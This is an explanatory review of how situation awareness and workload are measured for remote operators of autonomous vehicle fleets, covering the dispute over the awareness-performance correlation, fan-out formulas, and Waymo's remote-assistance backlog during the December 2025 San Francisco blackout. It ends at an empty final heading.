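# Situation awareness displays for operators of autonomous fleets: effects on intervention quality and workload

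## What a fleet operator does, and how awareness and workload are measured

A situation awareness display is any screen, map, alert or sound that helps a person keep track of machines that mostly run themselves. Here, that person is a fleet operator, who oversees two or more autonomous cars, drones, ships or robots from a control station, often far away, and steps in when one needs help. Designers add these displays in the hope that the operator will step in sooner and make better choices. But every added item takes time to read, and a display can take up more attention than it saves.

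An operator might oversee six driverless shuttles in a town centre. If Shuttle 4 stops because people are standing across its path, the operator has to notice, which is harder when five other shuttles are also sending video. The operator then has to understand whether the people are crossing slowly or have gathered round someone who has collapsed. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of crowd to show what automation can miss. A human driver might edge forward through ordinary pedestrians but would know not to do so around a casualty, and a self-driving car may not tell the two apart. The operator decides to send the shuttle down another street, gives the command and checks whether it works. In some real services, the operator has had less to do. In a Texas A&M University programme in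 Bryan, Texas, which the same paper describes, a call-centre operator authorised a restart when a shuttle had stopped for a pedestrian or an object.

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, lists the supervisor's jobs in their usual order: plan the course of action, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene to correct it, and learn from the result for the next plan. Fleet displays mostly support monitoring and intervention, though how much of either the operator has to do depends on how good the planning and instruction were.

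### Monitoring, assistance and driving

In remote monitoring, the operator watches the vehicles and directs them only if something goes wrong. The display shows the whole fleet in little detail, typically as a map with a marker for each vehicle, a word or colour for its state, and perhaps a row of small video feeds. The operator can open a closer view or call for help.

Remote assistance means giving a vehicle information or advice while its own software keeps driving. The operator's view narrows to one vehicle, showing its camera pictures, its sensor data and, if the software can supply one, a reason for the stop. The operator may confirm that the way is clear or suggest a route. In a Nissan scheme, operators draw a path around the obstacle on a screen and return control to the car, which then follows the path. How much power the operator has depends on what the software does when it receives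 an answer, or when it receives none. At level 5 of a ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the computer acts on its own suggestion only with the operator's approval, so a slow reply leaves the vehicle standing in the road. At level 6, the computer allows a limited time for a veto and then acts, so the vehicle goes ahead unchecked if the operator is too slow.

In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance with a wheel and pedals or a joystick, and sees the road as live video on several monitors or in a headset. This takes the operator's whole attention, so nobody is watching the other five shuttles unless a colleague takes them over.

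Sources use different names for the operator's jobs. Mutzenich and colleagues use "remote assistance" for breakdowns and passenger service, place advice to the vehicle under "remote management", and call steering from afar "remote control". An operator can do all of these jobs in one shift. A takeover is the operator's move from watching a vehicle to making decisions for it or controlling it.

### Awareness from a distance

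Researchers most often describe situation awareness with a three-level model by Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist. At level 1, perception, the operator sees that shuttle 4 is stationary and that people are standing in front of it. At level 2, comprehension, the operator combines this information with other details and works out what it means for the task. The people face inwards and one of them is lying down, so there has been an accident and the shuttle must not nudge forward. At level 3, projection, the operator predicts what will happen next. An ambulance will need the street, the street will stay blocked for a while, and shuttle 5 is due to turn into it in three minutes. Unlike a driver, who has to project the course of one vehicle, a fleet operator also has to see when a problem with one vehicle will affect another.

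On this view, an operator can have situation awareness without knowing everything about the situation. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) stress in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that it means knowing what is critical to the task and using that knowledge to look ahead. Awareness also goes out of date. Once the operator reroutes shuttle 4, the shuttle is on a different street with different traffic, and the operator has to start again from perception.

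A driver in the seat picks up much of this without trying. An operator outside the vehicle has only what the vehicle transmits. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, point out that a remote driver cannot physically feel the car's speed, the slope of the road or the weight of a load. On ships in rough seas, the crew often switch off the autopilot and steer by hand to feel how the ship moves, but someone steering from the shore cannot feel that motion.

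Any sound the vehicle sends arrives in poorer quality and is harder to hear over the noise of the control room, so the operator may never hear a change in the engine note that would worry a driver. There may also be blind spots between the cameras, and video gives weaker cues to depth than the real scene. If the operator can turn a camera, they may forget which way it is pointing. Mutzenich and colleagues describe an operator at a robot rescue competition in 2002 who turned his robot's camera to look at something more closely and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead when he was looking 90 degrees to the left, and he drove the robot into the crowd.

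Unlike a driver, an operator who answers a request for help also "drops in" on the scene without having seen what led up to it, such as the street filling up. The vehicle's sensors can make up for part of this. They may show things that a person on the spot would overlook or could not see, and other vehicles in the fleet can report what lies ahead.

An operator is out of the loop when automation has been doing the work and the operator no longer knows what the vehicle is doing and why. If the automation then fails, the operator has to work this out before acting, and may act late or wrongly.

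Restoring the missing cues is the obvious remedy, but Mutzenich and colleagues warn that each additional piece of information is one more thing the operator must absorb and decide about. Studies of these displays therefore usually measure workload alongside awareness.

### Four instruments: SAGAT, SPAM, SART and NASA-TLX

Awareness is a state of mind, so researchers have to ask operators about it. They can ask factual questions and score the answers, as in SAGAT and SPAM, or ask operators to rate their own awareness, as in SART. NASA-TLX is also a self-report, but it measures workload.

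SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, normally needs a simulator. Researchers first find out what an operator needs to know to do the job, usually by interviewing experienced people. They turn this into clear, relevant questions whose answers are either right or wrong. A question for the shuttle operator might be "Which of the six shuttles are standing still?" The operator works as usual until the simulation freezes at a random moment and the information disappears from view. The operator answers the questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. The score is the share of correct answers. Each question belongs to one of Endsley's levels, so researchers can also score the levels separately.

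Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) used the procedure with air traffic controllers in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*. A laptop beside the workstation beeped, the traffic froze, and the controller turned away from the radar display to answer questions by pressing a key. Each scenario had six questions. Three were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way.

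SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and the task running. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when there is a lull. In the study by Durso and colleagues, the signal was a call on the controller's telephone line. The experimenter read out the question, started a timer and stopped it at the answer. The score is the time the operator takes to answer correctly, and a shorter time counts as better awareness. This measure is based on the idea that good awareness sometimes means knowing where to look. A controller need not memorise an aircraft's call sign, but should be able to find it at once. The shuttle operator might be asked, "Will shuttle 5 reach the blocked street before shuttle 2?"

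The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire, usually given after the session, in which operators rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood what was going on. An item could read "How well did you understand what the fleet was doing?", with a scale from low to high. Because SART doesn't interrupt the session, it suits long missions and public roads, where traffic can't be frozen. But the ratings rely on memory and aren't checked against what happened, so an operator who never noticed that shuttle 4 had stopped can sincerely report excellent awareness.

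NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, measures workload. Sandra Hart of the Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s, according to NASA, as a questionnaire on paper. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes workload as what it costs the human operator to accomplish a mission's requirements. The manual from NASA sets out the procedure:

1. The operator rates the task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, which yields a number from 0 to 100.
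2. The operator goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times the operator picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight.
3. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the six products and divides by 15, the sum of the weights.

*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) gives the temporal demand question as "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" The older, longer wording, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), begins "How much time pressure did you feel" and then asks whether the pace was leisurely or frantic.

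With invented ratings for the shuttle operator, the sum looks like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 850 |

The workload score is 850 / 15, or about 57. Many researchers leave out the pairs and average the six ratings, which Hart calls the most common modification. This version, called Raw TLX, gives 43 for the same ratings, so scores from studies that used different versions are not directly comparable.

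A score of 57 is not high or low in itself. In 2006 Hart thought researchers were still a long way from finding a general "redline" above which workload is too great, though she suggested that pooling the hundreds of existing studies might help. Ratings of a task can also shift depending on the task just before it. The useful comparison is between the same operators with and without a display. A lower score is not always better, because an operator who gets very few calls in a shift may stop paying attention. Workload also helps determine how many vehicles one operator can serve, which researchers call fan-out.

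### What counts as a good intervention

None of these four instruments records what the operator did about shuttle 4. That is the matter of intervention quality, which has five measures:

- Correct action: the operator picks the right vehicle and gives it a command that suits its situation.
- Response time: the interval between the moment a vehicle needs help and the moment the operator gives an effective command. If the clock starts only at the alert, it leaves out the time that the vehicle stood waiting before any alert came.
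- Missed interventions: a vehicle needed help, and the operator gave none or gave it too late.
- Needless interventions: the operator interrupted a vehicle that would have managed alone.
- Outcome: what happened next to the vehicle, its passengers, the people nearby and the rest of the fleet, such as a collision, a delay or a completed trip.

To score the first three, researchers need to know exactly when help was necessary, and the simplest way is to create the problem themselves. Durso and colleagues had people playing pilots make scripted mistakes, such as reading an instruction back wrongly, and timed how long the controller took to correct each one. A fleet simulator can introduce a blocked street or a failed sensor in the same way. Measuring needless interventions requires periods when no vehicle needs help.

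The five measures have to be read together. An operator who halts every shuttle at the slightest doubt will miss nothing but will interrupt many shuttles that were running normally. An operator who always answers within two seconds will sometimes answer wrongly. Outcome matters most to passengers, but it depends partly on luck. For example, the operator may send a shuttle forward when they should not have, and the crowd may happen to part just before the shuttle reaches it.

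According to Green and colleagues, good awareness makes a good decision more probable but doesn't guarantee it. Awareness scores can rise while decisions stay the same. Suppose the shuttle company adds a panel that lists each vehicle's battery charge, speed and street. Operators who used to answer six in ten SAGAT questions correctly now answer nine, because several of the questions are about charge and location. Then shuttle 4 meets its crowd. The old alert already showed which shuttle had stopped. The operators need forty seconds to make out, on a grainy picture, whether somebody is lying on the ground, and the panel doesn't help with that. They choose the same detour after the same forty seconds. Later in the shift they overlook the same stranded shuttle and halt the same healthy one, and the passengers arrive no earlier than before. The operators know more about their fleet, but the added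 facts don't affect any of their decisions, and they have six more rows to read.

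## How closely awareness is linked to performance

Designers who add a situation awareness display assume that a better informed operator performs better. Researchers can check part of this by measuring awareness and performance in the same people, for example with SAGAT questions and an error count, and calculating the correlation between the scores. A correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, the awareness score doesn't help predict performance, and at 1 it predicts performance perfectly.

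Bakdash and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, pooled 678 results on the link between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The mean correlation was 0.26, though individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. Their 2020 preprint, with 492 effects, gave a mean of 0.24 and a range of −0.20 to 0.60, so the estimate changed little as more results were added.

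The team, mostly research psychologists at the US Army Research Laboratory, chose papers through a systematic search with criteria fixed beforehand. A separate paper, *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), gives an example of such criteria. It included a paper only if the paper reported an association between awareness and task performance as a correlation, or as something convertible to one, and at least one other paper used the same awareness measure. The size and direction of the result did not matter. Bakdash and colleagues also thought a proper systematic review would probably exclude papers with certain statistical errors, such as treating repeated measurements of one person as if they came from different people. One paper had 10 participants but tested its correlation as though there had been 54.

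### What a correlation of 0.26 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the two scores have in common. Here, 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.0676, so differences in awareness statistically account for about 7% of the variance in how fast operators respond. The other 93% is associated with other factors, including skill, the difficulty of the event, the controls, luck and measurement error.

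Another way to read the number is to split operators into a better informed half and a worse informed half, and ask how many of the better informed are also in the better performing half. Chance alone would give 50 in 100. If both scores follow a bell curve, the mean and the two ends of the range work out like this:

| Correlation | Shared variance | Better performers per 100 well-informed operators |
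|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 2% | 45 |
| 0.26 | 7% | 58 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 70 |

The range matters more to a designer than the mean, because the mean pools different tasks, people and measures, while somebody fitting out a shuttle control room needs to know how much awareness matters for one task. At 0.60, a display that keeps operators informed looks worth installing. At −0.15, the operators who score better on awareness do slightly worse at the job. The mean doesn't show which case applies to the control room. A rough calculation from the published range, again assuming a bell curve, puts about one effect in ten at zero or below. Bakdash and colleagues describe most of the variation as unexplained and systematic, rather than the result of chance differences between small samples.

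Some of the variation occurs even within single papers, among people doing the same task, because the link depends on which kind of awareness researchers compare with which kind of performance. In the air traffic control experiment by Durso and colleagues, one performance score was the number of control actions still waiting when the scenario ended. Controllers who were good at questions about the future left fewer actions waiting, but those who were good at questions about the present left more. This is a reason to be suspicious of a fleet display that improves only the operator's knowledge of where everything is now.

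### Why a correlation does not predict the effect of a display

Most of these correlations come from comparing different people. Experienced operators tend both to be more aware of the situation and to act better, and their experience could explain both. Good performance can also improve awareness. An operator who sorts out the first stranded shuttle quickly has time to check the rest of the fleet, and so answers more questions correctly. In either case, the correlation would not show that giving a struggling operator another panel improves the next intervention.

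Even if the whole correlation of 0.26 were causal, a display that raised awareness by one standard deviation, a large gain, would improve performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If response times in the shuttle control room had a standard deviation of 12 seconds, operators would save about 3 seconds, minus the time they spent reading the display. That saving could matter for a vehicle stopped on a level crossing, but would hardly matter for one waiting at a kerb.

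A weak correlation doesn't prove a display useless either. If every operator in a study already knows what matters, awareness scores barely differ and cannot correlate strongly with performance, yet taking the information away might be disastrous. A display can also improve an intervention without telling the operator much more, for instance by putting the right command next to the right vehicle. To find out whether a display helps, researchers have to assign it themselves, so that operators handle comparable events with and without it, and then score the interventions as well as the awareness. Bakdash and colleagues similarly conclude that something that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

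### Endsley's higher figure and the dispute over it

Endsley, who devised SAGAT and the three-level model, had reached a much more favourable result in her review of 243 studies, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021. She first assessed sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected from theory, such as one between novices and experts or between two display designs. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes, enough participants and separate results for each level or question, the figure was 94%. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%.

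The 94% comes only from the better conducted SAGAT studies, so 85.5% is probably the fairer number to compare with SPAM's 64%. High sensitivity helps anyone testing a display, because they are less likely to miss a real change in what operators know. However, it does not show whether the operators then choose a better detour.

Endsley looked at whether awareness scores predicted performance in a smaller set of 46 published papers. Objective measures were predictive in 89% of studies, with a mean correlation of 0.46. A correlation of that size explains 21% of the variance in performance, about three times as much as a correlation of 0.26.

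Much of the gap comes from the way Endsley counted. According to the 2020 critique by Bakdash and colleagues, a paper scored 1 if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, 0.5 if its best was marginal, and 0 otherwise. A paper with one significant result out of ten therefore scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten. They calculated that with a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the median in these papers, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant. A paper with three tests, also the median, has a 79% chance of at least one significant result, and so of a full score.

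The mean of 0.46 has a related problem, because Endsley averaged only the significant and marginal correlations. In a study of 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on her one-tailed criterion and about 0.27 to be marginal, so her average would have excluded a correlation of 0.26 from a study of that size.

To see how much the significance criterion mattered, Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers and took all 241 correlations reported in detail, 124 of which would have failed the criterion. With all of them included, the mean fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and by their estimate 92% of the effects lay below Endsley's average. The gap was smaller for SPAM than for SAGAT. Even 0.29 may be too high, because fourteen of the papers gave no figures for another 139 associations that were tested, either leaving the results out or noting only that they were not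 significant. The 38 papers also included a dozen that Bakdash and colleagues would probably have excluded from a systematic review.

Endsley had justified selecting results on the grounds that "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". This is fair, since knowing the battery charge of shuttle 2 should not help an operator recognise a casualty in front of shuttle 4, and including many irrelevant pairs of SA and performance measures will lower the mean correlation. But she used statistical significance to decide which pairs were relevant, so a relevant pair that failed to correlate could never count against the theory. Researchers could avoid this by declaring, before they see any data, which knowledge should help with which decision.

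In a commentary in *Human factors and ergonomics*, Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) repeat Endsley's figures of 89% and 0.46. They object that Bakdash and his co-authors ignored how different aspects of awareness logically connect with different aspects of performance, but they do not answer the complaint about selecting significant results. Until someone does, 0.26 to 0.29 is the better estimate of the average link, because 0.46 describes how strong the link looked in the cases where researchers found one.

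### The two reviews of 2026

Two newer reviews do not change this estimate much. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026, *Ergonomics*) combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Researchers often use "moderate" for correlations of around 0.3, which would be close to the lower estimates, but the word is too imprecise to settle the dispute.

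Only some of the 265 effects concern performance, because Yuan and colleagues mainly wanted to know what awareness depends on. Of the seven factors they identified, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. They also found six conditions that partly explain why these factors' influence varies from study to study. Designers can use these findings to judge when operators are likely to be well informed, but not when being well informed will improve performance.

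*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026, *Human Factors*) reviews 14 earlier systematic reviews, which together covered at least 477 studies and 38 measures. It compares the measures but does not calculate a new average correlation with performance. It concludes that SAGAT has the most evidence behind it and is the best available choice where a task can be frozen. However, nearly all the evidence on whether SAGAT measures what it should comes from reviews by Endsley, its inventor. The 2026 review acknowledges this and the critique of her method, but treats the concern as partly offset because the underlying studies, more than 200 of them, came from many different researchers. That helps address the concern about who collected the data, but not the concern about how Endsley selected correlations afterwards.

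The true correlation could be stronger than 0.26, because inconsistent measurement weakens correlations and the same review contains little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the awareness and performance scores both had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of about 0.37. However, the review also includes research on sport in which SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, possibly because athletes also need speed and strength. Fleet operators also need more than awareness, including a good video link and commands that the vehicle can carry out.

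### When SART partly measures workload

Many display evaluations use SART because self-ratings are easy to collect. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. Endsley attributes this to SART reflecting people's workload and their confidence in their own awareness. Operators also tend to rate their awareness higher after a session that went well, regardless of what they knew at the time.

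The overlap with workload is built into the score. Researchers usually add up three groups of ratings and combine them as follows:

SART score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

An operator who rates understanding at 14, demand at 15 and supply at 18 has an awareness score of 14 − (15 − 18) = 17. If a new display then sorts the alerts and the operator finds the shift less hectic, the demand rating might drop to 11. With the other ratings unchanged, the awareness score rises to 21, although the operator understands the fleet no better.

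NASA-TLX scores will probably fall in the same session, since they include ratings of mental demand and time pressure. A researcher might then report higher awareness and lower workload as two separate benefits of the display, when both questionnaires measured the same drop in demand. SART scores can also rise when a crowded display makes operators concentrate harder, because they may report a greater supply of attention, which adds to the score. This may be why SART and NASA-TLX scores rose together in some studies, even though the demand ratings alone would push them in opposite directions.

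Showing that a display raised awareness without adding workload therefore takes more than a higher SART score and an unchanged NASA-TLX score. Reporting SART's understanding ratings separately would help, though they are still self-ratings. Factual questions are better evidence, but workload can also affect SPAM results, because operators can put off a question until they are less busy, and a slow answer may only mean that they were busy. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that SPAM harmed performance or added to workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found such harm.

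Awareness and workload also do not always change together. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), participants operated unmanned vehicles on a space station inspection task. The study measured workload with a self-rating and a secondary task, and awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But for half of the participants, awareness was linked to only one of the two workload measures, and for another 30% it was linked to neither. For those operators, finding the work easier with a display would not indicate whether they knew more about their vehicles.

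## How many vehicles one operator can serve

A company that runs a fleet has to decide how many vehicles to give each operator. The basic estimate of this number, the fan-out, needs only two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can manage alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to put things right, which includes working out what is wrong, choosing a remedy and sending the command. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula that earlier researchers had proposed for ground robots:

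fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each shuttle runs for 600 seconds between problems and each problem takes the operator 30 seconds. After helping one shuttle, the operator has time to help 20 others before the first needs help again. Counting the first, one operator can serve 21 shuttles, and this number is called the fan-out.

An operator with 21 shuttles would be busy all the time, because 30 seconds for each shuttle adds up to the full 630-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With that limit, the operator could serve 14 shuttles.

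The estimate also depends heavily on what "serving" a vehicle involves, so the same operator can have different fan-outs for different tasks. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) found that experienced military drone operators could supervise up to 15 drones with moderate automation, but could control the mission and cameras of only three. Supervising meant checking each drone's health. When the operators did this by comparing 13 readings with a paper checklist, each drone took about five minutes, so checking five would take 25 minutes. They did better with a later version of the screen, which marked faults in orange and red. However, only five operators took part in the supervision study, and the same five tried each version at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

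### Adding the time that vehicles wait

The basic formula assumes that help begins the moment a vehicle needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add three kinds of waiting:

- Waiting for interaction: the operator is dealing with the vehicle but has not yet solved the problem.
- Waiting in a queue: the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- Waiting through lost awareness: the operator hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs help.

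Interaction time already includes the wait for interaction. The other two waits are added together as WT, and the formula becomes:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each shuttle waits 30 seconds, 20 of them because the operator hasn't noticed the problem, the estimate falls from 21 shuttles to 11. A new display might cut that 20-second delay by 10 seconds. But if the operator spends 10 seconds reading the display at each intervention, interaction time rises by the same amount and the estimate stays at 11.

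| Case | IT | Queue | Lost awareness | Fan-out, with NT at 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 30 s | 0 s | 0 s | 21 |
| With waiting | 30 s | 10 s | 20 s | 11 |
| Display saves 10 s, takes 2 s to read | 32 s | 10 s | 10 s | 12 |
| Display saves 10 s, takes 10 s to read | 40 s | 10 s | 10 s | 11 |
| Display saves 10 s, takes 15 s to read | 45 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 |

These calculations favor the slower displays because they hold queuing time at 10 seconds. In practice, extra time spent reading about one shuttle makes the next one wait longer. However, reading adds very little delay if the operator can do it in a lull.

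Cummings and Mitchell measured the effect of waiting in an experiment where 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones with one of four versions of a scheduling aid. Waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds in the queue. They made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the scheduling aid. The drop was 36% even when the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

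This supports giving operators displays that help them notice problems sooner, but the percentages are rough. Only three people used each version of the aid, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the results to other domains. They also had to infer lost awareness from inactivity, measuring it as the time when a drone needed attention and the operator wasn't doing anything. An operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it without touching the mouse would have counted as unaware.

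The formula counts a vehicle's waiting time as operator time, but while shuttle 2 is queuing, the operator is working on shuttle 1, and those seconds already count as shuttle 1's interaction time. The length of a queue also depends on the size of the fleet, which is what the formula is supposed to predict, so waits measured with four drones are of little use for estimating the queue with 12. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone can control, rather than a prediction. The formula is more useful for comparing two displays on the same task than for deciding how many people to hire.

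### When requests arrive together

Both formulas use averages and assume that vehicles run into trouble independently. That assumption is often wrong for a fleet in one city, where a parade, a flood or a failed phone network can stop dozens of vehicles within minutes.

A hypothetical robotaxi service has 70 operators who each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 vehicles, the last of which will wait more than four minutes. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, the operators need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

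The hourly average would not show any of this. Ten minutes at 200 requests a minute and 50 minutes at 100 come to an average of about 117, below the limit of 140.

In a surge, a few seconds of reading time make a large difference to the backlog. If a display cut the time per answer to 25 seconds, operators could handle 168 requests a minute, and 320 vehicles would be waiting after ten minutes instead of 600. If it raised the time per answer to 35 seconds, 800 would be waiting. Preventing 30% of the requests would leave no backlog.

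A common cause can also reduce the neglect time of every vehicle at once. If the shuttles in the earlier example met a problem every 60 seconds instead of every 600, the basic fan-out would fall from 21 to 3, even with the same operator and display.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, had such a surge on 20 December 2025. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

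Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for an answer. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the days after the blackout, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

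They also worked for the first few hours of this one. Some lights had failed by noon, and the cars crossed those junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars waiting for confirmation stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

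Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Some cars stopped more than once, and Waymo says the total includes stops for heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour, so it doesn't measure how many cars got stuck waiting for an operator.

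During the blackout, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. The city's emergency management director told the hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. She said city responders had to move many of the stalled cars. Waymo knew of only two that first responders had moved.

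Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. At the hearing, Waymo's incident response manager said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

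In Cummings and Mitchell's terms, the cars' delay was mainly time spent in a queue. Loss of situation awareness, the largest source of delay in their experiment, probably mattered less for the individual operators, because each car signalled when it needed help. A fuller picture of each junction would have shortened the queue only if it had helped those operators answer faster. The people managing the service needed a different kind of awareness, because they had to recognise that hundreds of similar requests had one cause and would keep coming.

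The order in which operators answer requests also matters, since a car in front of a fire engine should not have to wait behind 50 cars on quiet streets. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make Waymo's delays much worse than the shortage of operators alone would. He based this on problems he had seen elsewhere in the industry. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. In such a jam, operators may need to free one particular car first, and a system that handles each car as a separate case doesn't show them which one.

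Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that managers can react sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo product director said at the hearing that cars told of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Waymo also described a system for deciding which operational problems to handle first.

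The blackout marker is likely to help most in a similar outage, because it removes requests instead of helping operators answer them faster. But it also removes a human check. Whether that makes the crossings less safe depends on how often operators had told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, and Waymo has not disclosed how often their answers change a car's plan. The marker also wouldn't reduce the different requests that an earthquake or a flood might produce. To handle a surge of those, Waymo would still depend on how many operators it has and the order in which they answer requests.

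How much a queue matters also depends on what each vehicle does while it waits. The self-driving truck company Aurora (2026) told a US senator that its trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote specialist answers. A safely parked truck can wait ten minutes without endangering anyone else, unlike a robotaxi in the middle of a junction.

### Why 70 operators for 3,000 cars does not measure workload

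Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents (Waymo's term for its operators) were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave the same figures on 31 March. That is about 43 vehicles per operator on duty.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its operators wait in a shared pool, answer a request from any car they are certified to help, and return to the pool. The figure of 43 is therefore not a fan-out, because no operator watches a group of 43 cars. Operators answer requests within seconds on average. Waymo also wrote that cars resolve the vast majority of requests on their own before an operator answers. An operator's workload therefore depends on how many requests still need an answer and how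 long each one takes.

The published figures are consistent with very different workloads at the same staffing ratio. Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy operators on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which makes about 34 trips per operator-hour. If one trip in three needed an answer and each answer took 30 seconds, operators would be busy about 9% of the time. If every trip needed three answers, they would be busy 85% of the time, above the 70% at which performance tends to suffer.

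Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies he asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to say how often their operators intervene. Waymo argued that the numbers would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. It said it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and that the number of requests per mile has fallen substantially as the software has improved.

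The figure of 70 also covers people with different jobs, including a team in the United States that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Waymo certifies operators for particular kinds of request, so only some of them may be able to handle a surge of one kind. Because the pool serves every city, a blackout in San Francisco can leave fewer operators for cars in Phoenix.

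Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its own letter to Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its operators are, which is a more useful measure. If they are too busy, it can bring in more people, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. This comes close to managing the 70% limit directly, although Zoox didn't disclose how busy operators must be before it acts or how often it does so.

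### Long quiet shifts

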